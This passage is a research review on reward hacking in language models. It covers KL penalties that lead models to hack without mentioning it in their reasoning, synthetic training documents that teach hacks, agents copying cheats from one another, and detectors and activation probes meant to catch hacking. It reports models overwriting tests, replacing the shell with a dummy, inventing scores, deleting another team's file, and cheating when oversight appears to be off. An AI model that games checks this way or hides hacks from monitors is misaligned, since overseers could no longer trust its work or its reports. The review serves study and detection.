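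The models might also have worked out the hack in their internal computations, which is hard to distinguish from memorisation. UK AISI expected a model that reasoned internally about hacking to misbehave more widely than one that had memorised a trick, but the models that hacked without mentioning it did not show much wider misbehaviour. The team therefore favours the explanation that the penalty suppresses reasoning the model would otherwise write, but says it would need more experiments to be sure.

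One of the March experiments also suggests that silent hacking can arise without a KL penalty. Olmo 32B had already trained on synthetic documents about the hacks, and a configuration mistake also gave it the prompt describing them. It used the hacks without mentioning them. Golechha and colleagues had set β to 0 (no KL penalty) for their synthetic-document runs, and this experiment probably used the same setting, although the post doesn't say so explicitly. They checked for mentions with a keyword search, which could miss an admission in unusual words. Qwen's 70% is firmer evidence, because the team stated the penalty setting and used a language model to check the reasoning.

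So a KL penalty can make silent hacking more common, but removing it does not guarantee that a model will mention its hacks. Much seems to depend on the starting model. After the same training without a penalty, Olmo 32B described its hacks, while Qwen mostly concealed them.

### Ways to keep the hack in the reasoning

The simplest remedy is to drop the penalty, but that also removes any effect it had in keeping the reasoning readable. UK AISI tried two other remedies.

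The team first applied the penalty only to the output (the code), leaving the reasoning free to depart from the prior. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. One sentence in the post has the penalty only on the reasoning instead, but the heading, caption and summary all refer to the output. Penalizing the output also makes more sense, since the aim was to let the model reason more freely.

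After this change, about half of the reasoning was still unfaithful. If suppression of the reasoning were the whole explanation, almost all of it should have been faithful, as it was for Olmo without a penalty. So either the penalty on the code also had some effect, or the result varied by chance. That penalty may have slowed the learning of the hack and given the model longer to settle into a habit of honest-looking reasoning, but this is a guess.

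The second remedy kept the full KL penalty and subtracted 0.5 points whenever a language-model judge flagged reasoning that did not match the code. A successful hack earned 4 points, so the model still had a strong incentive to hack. Its reasoning became almost completely faithful. This is unsurprising, because 0.5 is more than three times the penalty of 0.14 for mentioning the hack, as calculated above.

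The judge that imposed this penalty was also the monitor that measured faithfulness. A model can learn to satisfy a particular judge without becoming more open in general, just as Wen and colleagues' policies learned to satisfy hurried human evaluators. UK AISI raises this worry itself and does not recommend the penalty without further study. A check by a different monitor, or by people, would show how much of the improvement was real.

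Hacking openly may also make other misbehaviour more likely. The team tested the trained models on the misbehaviour that Anthropic had studied, with scenarios such as disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague. Models that hacked with faithful reasoning misbehaved about three times as often as those that hacked silently. This was true of both the model trained without a KL penalty and the one trained with the penalty and a reward for faithfulness. The second model was still penalised for moving away from the prior, so the lack of a penalty can't be the only reason for the difference.

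UK AISI suggests that a model that repeatedly writes about cheating may come to treat cheating as part of how it behaves, while one that hacks without mentioning it may have learned only a trick. If so, developers who make hacking easier to see in the reasoning could also make its side effects worse. But not all the March results fit this pattern. Olmo 7B scored 4.0% on the combined measure of misbehaviour with β at 0 and 4.3% with β at 0.02, although its reasoning was much less faithful with the penalty. Misbehaviour also varied widely between models and between tests, so the threefold difference may not hold elsewhere.

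### When two rewards pull the reasoning apart

UK AISI relates its result to a framework by Kaufmann et al. (2026), at Google DeepMind, for predicting when training will make a model's reasoning less informative. The framework divides the reward into two parts:

R = R_out + R_cot.

R_out depends on the prompt and the final output, such as whether the code passes the tests, while R_cot depends on the prompt and the text of the reasoning. R_out therefore influences the reasoning only through the reasoning's effect on the output, whereas R_cot acts directly on the wording.

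The two rewards are aligned if reasoning that scores well on R_cot also helps the model earn R_out, as when R_cot rewards sound steps in a mathematical argument. They are orthogonal if the model can satisfy R_cot and still describe what it is doing. For example, a model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still write that it will hack the tests. The rewards are in conflict if text that scores well on R_cot can't describe the computation that R_out requires. For example, R_cot might penalize writing about hacking when only a hack can pass the tests.

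Kaufmann et al. tested these predictions in two environments. In one, a model had to put a backdoor (a deliberate hidden weakness) into code while a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model had to follow a series of coin flips and report the final state while the monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. A length penalty counted as a conflict in the coin task because it pushed the model into abbreviations that no longer had a clear meaning.

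Conflicting rewards made the reasoning much harder for the monitor to follow, while aligned or orthogonal rewards made little difference. Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to learn. Kaufmann et al. attribute this to a strong tendency in language models to reason openly, which only heavy training pressure overcomes. This tendency would be a benefit of the imitation prior, and may help explain why some earlier experiments did not produce hidden reasoning even though the reward favoured it.

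UK AISI argues that a KL penalty amounts to a hidden R_cot. Even though the designers never wrote a reward for the reasoning, the KL term gives every reasoning token a small bonus or penalty that depends on how likely the prior was to write it. If the prior's usual reasoning is an honest attempt and the highest-scoring code is a hack, this implicit reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the code.

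Kaufmann et al.'s work does not fit UK AISI's result exactly. Kaufmann et al. mainly consider reasoning that the model needs to reach its output, whereas UK AISI thinks its own effect depends on the model being able to hack without the reasoning. If the hack did need the reasoning, UK AISI expects that the reward for passing the tests would outweigh the KL penalty, so the model would keep describing the hack. In the coin task, however, the model needed its written working, and the conflicting reward still made that working unreadable. So a strong enough KL penalty might also obscure necessary reasoning, but probably by making the model less capable or its wording more ambiguous rather than by replacing the plan with an unrelated honest one.

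The framework also suggests that a KL penalty should not push a model to stop mentioning its hacks if the prior often mentions shortcuts when it takes them. Developers who want a penalised model to mention its hacks could first train the reference model to do so more often, for example on supervised examples in which the writer admits to a shortcut.

### A penalty applied to the reasoning directly

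Designers can also penalise incriminating reasoning on purpose. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI researchers used one language model to monitor another's reasoning for hacks on coding tasks, then made the monitor part of the training reward. A little optimisation with this reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents. But Kaufmann et al. point out that models trained in this kind of environment tend to learn to keep hacking without mentioning it.

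Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small existing run in which training acted directly on a model's reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

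Anyone who tracked hacking by counting those words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. The figures also suggest that the model still mentioned most of its hacks. If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. In that case, most of the drop in hacking-related words came from the model writing about its hacks more briefly or in milder terms. A monitor that interpreted the reasoning could still have caught nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end of the run, but a keyword search would have done much worse.

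Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden, presumably from the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. Cheng also notes that Gemini models do better than OpenAI's on CoTControl, which measures how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Models with less control might respond more slowly to the same pressure.

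An explicit penalty for mentioning hacks applies only when a monitor recognises the mention, so a model can avoid it by choosing words that the monitor misses. The coding agent might write that it will "use the known values for reliability" instead of "hard-code the expected outputs". Under a KL penalty, this euphemism would reduce the penalty only if the prior was more likely to write it than the original wording. A KL penalty applies to every departure from the prior, including useful ones, whether or not anyone thought of hacking.

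An explicit penalty for mentioning hacks always discourages admissions, whereas a KL penalty discourages them if the prior seldom makes them and helps preserve them if the prior often does. A model that began by openly describing its shortcuts might therefore keep doing so for longer under an explicit penalty if a KL term held it near its starting point, although none of these experiments combined the two penalties.

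### What developers disclose

How much this matters for the most capable models depends on how their developers train them. UK AISI reports that most open training recipes for leading models, including those of DeepSeek and Kimi, use a KL penalty or something similar. But DeepSeek's coefficient for R1-Zero was a twentieth of the 0.02 that UK AISI used. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leave it out. Developers of proprietary models mostly keep these details secret.

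Other parts of training can put similar pressure on the reasoning. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own text and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token, which is much like a KL penalty with the stronger model as the reference. If the stronger model reasons about honest solutions, the student may learn to do so even when its code is a hack. Penalties for length and rewards for varied wording also affect the reasoning, although UK AISI thinks such general pressures are less able to push a model in one specific direction.

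Some developers say publicly that they do not train on the chain of thought. UK AISI argues that any developer who says this should also disclose KL penalties and other indirect rewards. A company that never explicitly rewarded the reasoning could make the claim sincerely and still have trained its model not to mention its hacks.

UK AISI's setting was narrow. It had three simple hacks that worked on every problem, and the prompt described them. Developers may filter out tasks with such obvious weaknesses, and larger models may reason more faithfully to begin with. Developers could look for the same effect in their own training records by checking whether a model at first reasons about a hack, then stops writing the reasoning but keeps using the hack.

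## Does the prior supply the exploits?

An agent may find an exploit through random exploration or learn it from its training text. The seekers in the 2019 hide-and-seek experiment had no text to learn from and started surfing boxes only after 380 million games. A language model has read about test files, early exits and objects that compare equal to anything, so it can try exploits that use them almost immediately, though the people reviewing its work may also have read about these exploits.

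Suppose the shortest program that ends a test run early is eight tokens long, and the model chooses each token from 50,000 options. A network that picked tokens at random would write this program about once in 4 × 10³⁷ attempts. A pretrained model might write it once in 10,000 attempts at a hard problem, or once in 100 if its training text discussed the trick at length. With that extra text, reinforcement learning could first reward the trick after an average of 100 attempts instead of 10,000.

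### Adding hacks to the training text

Researchers can test whether text supplies an exploit by adding descriptions of the exploit to the training data. MacDiarmid et al. (2025) did this at Anthropic, in a study that UK AISI later repeated. According to Golechha and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers continued training a pretrained model on synthetic documents about ways to hack coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments where those hacks worked, taken from Anthropic's production training. In another version, they described the hacks in the prompt instead.

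For the replication, Golechha and colleagues generated about 70,000 documents in the style of news articles, research papers and blog posts. These covered the three hacks from their other experiments: the object that equals anything, the early exit and the extra configuration file. They trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on the documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three hacks in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models.

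Although the models knew about the hacks, they used them very rarely on vulnerable coding tasks with no hints. The original models never used them. Golechha and colleagues then trained each model twice with reinforcement learning, without describing the hacks in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The GPT-OSS models had absorbed at least some of the information. When a prompt described the hacks, they attempted them more often than they had before reading the documents. All four models also learned to hack in the accidental runs that combined the documents with a prompt describing the hacks. The GPT-OSS models probably knew the hacks but tried them too rarely for the reward to reinforce them. They may have had stronger habits of attempting the task honestly, because OpenAI had already trained them to follow instructions and reason, whereas the Olmo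 models read the documents straight after pretraining.

A useful control would be to train Olmo on the same weak tests without the documents. The original models never used the hacks, so learning would probably start much more slowly, but the documents may not be necessary.

Anyone who had read the 70,000 documents would know which three tricks to look for and could find most uses of them with a simple search of the code. Nobody can read all the text used to train a commercial model, but engineers could follow the knowledge test and ask the model many general questions about reward hacking, then use its answers to start a list of exploits to search for.

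### Hacks that nobody pointed out

Models can also learn to hack without synthetic documents or hints. In a 2026 experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, on varied coding tasks with exploitable tests. They used no KL penalty and arranged the tasks to encourage exploration. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily.

The models mostly used familiar hacks, such as overwriting tests, copying expected outputs, exiting early, creating objects that compare equal to anything and computing answers before a timer started. Several match hacks in the synthetic documents or in METR's transcripts of o3. So although the researchers trained the models only with reinforcement learning, the models probably drew on ordinary descriptions of these tricks in their earlier training text.

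A pretrained model can combine familiar parts into an exploit that nobody had listed in advance. The researchers built some tasks whose tests the model could not overwrite or special-case, and expected that it would have to think carefully about each problem to get around them. GPT-OSS instead replaced the shell, the program that ran the test commands, with a dummy that always reported success. A system administrator would understand this hack as soon as they saw it in a log, but the researchers hadn't thought to guard against it.

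The models were less inventive in unfamiliar environments. They often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, even when searching the files would have revealed a better one. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to seek reward. If so, reviewers who know the tricks could anticipate much of what these models will do, although a model that searched more persistently would be harder to predict.

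*Investigating reward hacking*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes djinn, a testbed in which recalling known tricks helps less. EleutherAI wrote roughly 750 coding problems for it, with 26 kinds of exploit. The easiest exploit only requires putting a particular string in a comment. In a harder one, the grader computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submission, so the submission can change those inputs to cases with known answers. The problem descriptions contain clues to the exploits, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

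Each kind of exploit has its own weak grader, and a secure grader checks whether the program works. The gap between the two scores measures hacking. When EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, this gap grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that growth was not hacking, because the weak graders also passed honest attempts that had bugs. The models learned to hack at a substantial rate only when prompted to look for exploits.

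No model could remember an arbitrary comment string from its training text, so it would have to work out that exploit from the clues. This may be one reason learning was slow. EleutherAI instead suspects it was slow because Qwen models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another.

### From known hacks to new ones

EleutherAI tested this by fine-tuning models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then giving them problems with 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

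Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were some exceptions, such as an exploit that involved replacing mock functions (stand-ins that programmers use in tests), which both models managed only after fine-tuning. The results suggest that earlier training supplied most of the ability, and that practice with some hacks made GPT-OSS more likely to use others.

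A reviewer who searched only for the 13 exploits in the fine-tuning data would have missed every new one. Asking the original model to attack each task would give a better list, because that model could already find many of the exploits that the fine-tuned model later used.

A model can also pick up a hack from another agent's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

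The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Vaid found that agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted cheated on the new problem at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for those whose earlier record had been empty. This suggests that the example did more than supply code to copy, and may have changed what the agents treated as acceptable. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

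If agents copy a cheat from each other, a reviewer who has found one instance should find the others more easily, since the copies are likely to look similar. But if the reviewer rejects the cheat and leaves it in the shared record, other agents can still learn it. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, so a reviewer could start by checking the neighbours of any agent caught cheating.

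### Does hacking show up in other behaviour?

MacDiarmid et al. found that learning to hack changed how a model behaved in other settings, so a test unrelated to coding might reveal the hacking. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced this wider misbehaviour. The idea is that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to associate hacking with breaking the rules.

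The replication's results were less consistent. After training on the documents and learning to hack, Olmo 7B tried to frame a colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in the other. Olmo 32B did so in 25% and 15%. But Golechha and colleagues saw much less change on most of the other tests. Inoculation prompting didn't clearly help, and the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor in that experiment occurred with inoculation prompts.

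Wider misbehaviour also appeared in GPT-OSS 120B, which never learned to hack from the documents alone. It scored significantly worse on the combined measure of misbehaviour after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid et al. had seen no such effect from documents alone. Anyone using these tests to detect hacking would have wrongly suspected GPT-OSS 120B.

The GPT-OSS and Kimi models trained without documents hacked often but scored close to zero on Anthropic's tests of wider misbehaviour, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training too. The researchers tried to provoke misbehaviour with prompts that called hacking evil and forbade it. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, and scores on the misbehaviour tests barely changed.

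The difference may arise because synthetic documents group several tricks together as "reward hacking", which the model may associate with untrustworthy characters. A model that learns the tricks one at a time from rewards may not make that association. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. Whatever the cause, good behaviour on unrelated tests is weak evidence that a model doesn't hack.

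### Shortcuts in realistic work

Most of the coding tasks discussed so far were very hard or had deliberately weakened graders. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave agents multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly but that also contained shortcuts like those in existing public benchmarks. The four task families were building a data pipeline, investigating service logs, speeding up code and reconstructing missing records from several files. Each family had six steps, which agents could do separately or in a chain, where later steps used the results of earlier ones.

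Agents had a command line, Python and 15 minutes per task. The prompt didn't mention grading or oversight, but the agents could find grading scripts and other useful files near their inputs. Thaman logged every command, file read and file change, and used fixed rules to classify exploits into six categories, such as tampering with the grader or reading leaked answers.

In one task, an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls. o3 listed the files in the task's folder, found one that contained the answers and copied them in two calls. The answers were correct, so they passed the hidden check on the output, and the shortcut was visible only in the log of file reads.

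In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never loaded the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy scores. The checker accepted the submission, but recomputing the scores on hidden data exposed the hack. So even two easily understood hacks can require different detectors.

The table shows how often some of the 13 models used an exploit. The harder versions of the tasks had the same exploits but took more work to solve honestly, with larger files, tighter limits and more hidden checks.

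| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models hacked more on the harder tasks. The increases for the two Claude models were too small to be reliable individually, because Thaman ran only 40 task instances per model outside the chains, but the overall pattern was clear. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for a penalised agent, which hacked mostly where honest work rarely succeeded. A model that never hacks on easy tests may therefore still hack on difficult work.

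DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero make the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and pretraining. Both would have learned any exploits that pretraining taught, yet R1-Zero hacked more than 20 times as often on standard tasks. Thaman treats this as strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning increases hacking. But R1-Zero also lacked the supervised training that V3 received, so part of the gap may exist because R1-Zero never learned to imitate careful work.

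Longer chains produced more hacking, and the rate rose sharply at five steps. In every task family, step five is the first one the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive once an agent can no longer tell whether its honest answer is right.

Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, which usually presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save effort. R1-Zero's rationale for inventing scores was "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". An overworked employee might write the same, so the rationale, like the exploit, may come from the human prior. A reader who knew what the task required could recognize the exploit, but a search for words such as "cheat" would miss it.

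Thaman also tested ordinary defences, such as protecting the grading files, restricting file access and checking each step. Across all models and tasks, these reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed the success rate. Such simple defences could work only because most of the exploits were ones an engineer would expect. However, fixed rules count only the kinds of exploit that someone has defined, so this result doesn't rule out stranger ones.

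### Why models with similar priors differ

Language models from different companies all start by imitating large amounts of mostly human text, but they hack at very different rates, which suggests that the text alone does not determine how much they hack. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, covering 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as 62.8%.

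Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. Deleting a large file is an obvious way to free space, so the agent didn't need to recall a special trick. A reviewer would have to know who was using the file to recognise the problem.

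The companies don't all train on the same text, and their models differ in ability, so the spread in rates can't be due only to later training. But the models with the lowest rates are also very capable and almost certainly know how to tamper with a scorer, so knowing about exploits doesn't lead them to use exploits often.

Google DeepMind has more direct evidence about which stage of training matters. Its interpretability team gave the pretrained base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the finished models on a range of safety tests. In the reward-hacking test, a model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it couldn't edit, and another model judged whether it had cheated.

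The partly trained and finished models gave very similar results across the tests. This suggests that most of these two Gemini models' tendency to cheat on this kind of task was present before reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and they don't claim this holds for other model families.

The result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that human-written text supplies the exploits and reinforcement learning leads the model to use them. Supervised examples are also part of the imitation prior, and they can teach a model to take shortcuts or to avoid them. If some of these examples came from models already trained with reinforcement learning, the new model might even learn habits that began as reward hacking in those models. A developer who wanted less hacking could change these examples far more easily than the pretraining text.

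How likely a model is to cheat also depends on its situation. In a 2026 study of why models game tasks, researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The automated check on both requirements was temporarily off. In one run, the model met the time limit by spoiling the charts' colours, and wrote in its reasoning that the check would not catch this.

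The researchers then restarted that run many times from just before the decision. When they added a notice that the check was working again, the model stopped submitting the spoiled version as finished. A notice that the check was still off had at most a small effect. This shows that whether a model expects oversight can affect whether it cheats, so its behaviour under a working check would be a poor guide to its behaviour without one. The original behaviour was rare, occurring in 2 of 77 runs.

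The same study found that models described similar behaviour differently. GPT-OSS 120B called its shortcuts cheating and considered whether anyone would notice. DeepSeek V4 Pro more often reasoned its way to the conclusion that it had succeeded. When its timing measurements were unreliable, it added up rough estimates that came to just under the 150-millisecond target and submitted the work. A monitor could follow both models' reasoning, but it would need to check DeepSeek's estimates to see that the model had missed the target.

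## How well do current detectors catch hacking by pretrained models?

Language models can recognise most hacks when they read a transcript, but they do much worse on some datasets than on others. The broadest test is RH-Detect, for which Quan and colleagues converted eleven public datasets, with 92,761 entries, to a common format. They tested detectors on 5,021 responses from six of the datasets, and about half of the responses were hacks.

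School of Reward Hacks contains short tasks with a stated but flawed scoring measure, such as writing a recommendation letter that earns marks for positive words. A second dataset, published under the name Jozdien, covers code and questions about literature. A third has 50 computing problems, with the grader's expected answers in a file that the model can read. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model solves arithmetic puzzles and can rewrite the tests. MALT contains METR's transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, and TRACE is the set of coding transcripts that Deshpande and colleagues used.

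### Detectors that read the transcript

Each detector read one task and response, without the dataset's name or label, and estimated the probability that the response was a hack. The table gives the AUROC, which is how often a detector scores a random hack higher than a random honest response. Pan and colleagues used the same measure for their detectors. For the other columns, a detector flags a response if it puts the probability of hacking at 50% or more.

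| Detector | AUROC | Honest responses flagged | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.2% | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96.0% | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 96.0% | 9.4% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.6% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.0% | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81.7% | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

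Testing one of these detectors on the whole set cost less than $5, so larger models might do better.

Qwen, Gemini and the two Llama models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Both datasets contain transcripts of agents using tools over many turns, and Quan and colleagues conclude that monitoring such agents needs the most work. But most of the drop seems to come from TRACE. Every example in their deception category comes from MALT, and these make up 407 of MALT's 419 transcripts. Qwen 3.5 Flash judged 91% of that category correctly, so its accuracy on TRACE must have been about 72%. Since both datasets involve tool use, tool use can't fully explain the drop. The MALT result may be too favourable, because Quan and colleagues left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed over a quarter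 of MALT.

Accuracy also varied with the type of hack. The same four detectors were 98% to 100% accurate on reward tampering, 79% to 92% on gaming an evaluation, and 54% to 72% on exploiting the surrounding software, though the last category had only 43 examples. The near-perfect accuracy on tampering is less impressive because all of those examples come from Countdown-Code, where the hack is to remove one particular check from the test file.

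Quan and colleagues also varied what the detector could read. When they removed the model's reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC on a sample of 800 responses fell slightly, from 97.7% to 95.0%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, tested on a larger set, improved from 77.9% to 84.9%, which fits Howe and Carroll's finding that reasoning can mislead a weak monitor. With only the reasoning to read, both detectors scored about 65%, possibly in part because many of the responses contain no marked reasoning.

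### Detectors that learn surface features

A detector can also be trained on known hacks. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five of the six datasets at a time and tested it on the remaining one. Its average AUROC rose from 86% to 90%. On the Jozdien data, AUROC rose from 75% to 98%, but on School of Reward Hacks it fell from 87% to 73%.

A fall like this suggests that the detector had learned features that merely accompanied hacking in its training data, such as a format or a turn of phrase. If every hack in the training data were a row of if-statements, a detector could score perfectly by looking for if-statements, then miss the same answers stored in a table. When Quan and colleagues trained the detector on free-form responses, it reached 99.7% on new free-form responses but only 44.5% on multiple-choice ones. Surface features may not fully explain the gap, because many of the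 multiple-choice examples concern flattery, which the free-form examples don't cover.

An imitation prior could help such a detector by keeping exploits close to the human shortcuts in its training data. RH-Detect can't test this, because pretrained language models wrote all the responses. About 85% of the responses also come from four datasets whose creators prompted models to hack. The scores therefore mostly measure how well detectors recognise hacks written on request, which may differ from hacks that emerge during reinforcement learning.

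### Reading the reward model

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses the reward model's activations, which contain more information about an answer than the model's single score. The detector doesn't depend on the text looking odd.

In the first stage, two networks, the Hacker and the Auditor, compete while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker starts as a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers. It then trains to get a high reward without the Auditor flagging its answers, while a KL penalty discourages it from moving away from its starting point. The Auditor learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred.

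Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues needed a way to choose examples. For each prompt, they had one answer that people preferred and one that people rejected. The difference between the reward model's activations for these two answers gives a direction that should roughly represent improvement. They then scored each of the Hacker's answers by

S = (1 − C) · G,

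where C measures how closely the change from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer follows that direction, and G measures how far its reward exceeds the preferred answer's. Suppose the rejected answer earns 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so that G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.2, and the answer is probably just very good. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8, and the answer probably earned its reward some other way.

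In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine. Among answers with similarly high rewards, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. If the estimate is squared, a typical genuine answer keeps about 79% of its reward and a typical exploit about 4%. GPT-4, given only the text, separated the two groups less clearly, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

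Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gamed coding tests from 4% to 57%. A KL penalty held the rate to 44%, and the Auditor together with a KL penalty held it to 18%. The model gave in to users who disagreed with a correct answer 34% of the time before reinforcement learning, 68% after it, 54% with a KL penalty and 36% with the Auditor.

The detection figures are harder to interpret. Beigi and colleagues report an AUROC of 84% for an Auditor trained and tested on code, but elsewhere they say it wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine code answers and missed 5.2% of exploits. Those error rates imply an AUROC of at least 89%, so the figures probably come from different sets of answers. The Auditor also had trouble detecting types of hack it hadn't been trained on. Its AUROC was 75% to 77% when it was trained on flattery and tested on padding, or the reverse, but only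 55% to 62% when it was trained on either of these and tested on code, or the reverse.

This method depends on human examples. The reward model was a pretrained language model, the genuine answers were ones that people preferred, and the Hacker stayed near a human-like starting point. An agent without a human prior might write text so unlike the reward model's training data that the reward model's activations would mean little. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the Auditor may also miss failures that follow the preferred direction or come from flaws in the preference data. A wrong answer that persuades people, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, could therefore pass.

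### Reading the policy

The policy's activations might reveal a hack even if its answer looks normal. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) provides the best evidence that an imitation prior helps with this. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the test function. They chose models that dated from before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became routine.

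To find a representation of cheating, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations other than coding. In one pair, one sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything, because the score counts closures, and the other describes fixing the underlying problem. Wu and Tang averaged the differences between the model's activations for the two sentences across 60 of the pairs. This gave a direction in the model's activations that should represent taking a shortcut. In all 20 remaining pairs, the shortcut sentence scored higher along this direction.

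During training, activations moved along this direction when the model hacked. The direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 97%, while directions for wordiness, formality and coding style scored between 51% and 57%. It hardly changed during reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the directions before and after (1 would mean no change). So the models already represented something like gaming a measure before reinforcement learning, either from pretraining or from learning to follow instructions.

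This experiment tested one conspicuous exploit, which a search for changes to the test function would also have caught. The training used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001, so the result is weak evidence about a strong penalty. An agent that had never seen human text might also have distinctive activations when it hacked, but researchers couldn't use English sentences to find them and would first need examples of its hacks.

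In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar direction in Qwen3.5-27B during coding runs that averaged about 80,000 tokens. They compared passages where the model hacked with passages where it declined to. When they translated the direction into words, the closest included "trick" and "disguised", while the opposite direction gave "confirm" and "correct". This also suggests that the model represents hacking with ordinary human concepts. However, they had only 103 transcripts, and they didn't test whether the direction existed before reinforcement learning. The signal also fluctuated sharply just before a hack, so a monitor that averages over a long passage might miss it.

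Wilhelm and colleagues tested their activation classifiers on models whose fine-tuning data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples. Although the classifiers were trained on only the two extremes, they agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers (F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.95). The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen. However, these models learned to hack from supervised examples, and the classifiers may partly have detected the style of those examples.

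A representation of cheating helps detection only if the model uses it when it hacks, which may be why Wen and colleagues' probe failed on their models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes showing the model the same fixed solutions throughout training, so that a change in a probe's score reflects a change in the model rather than in what it wrote. This could help to show when such representations change. Using a detector in training can also weaken it, as Wong, Engels and Nanda found with both activation probes and language-model judges in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026).

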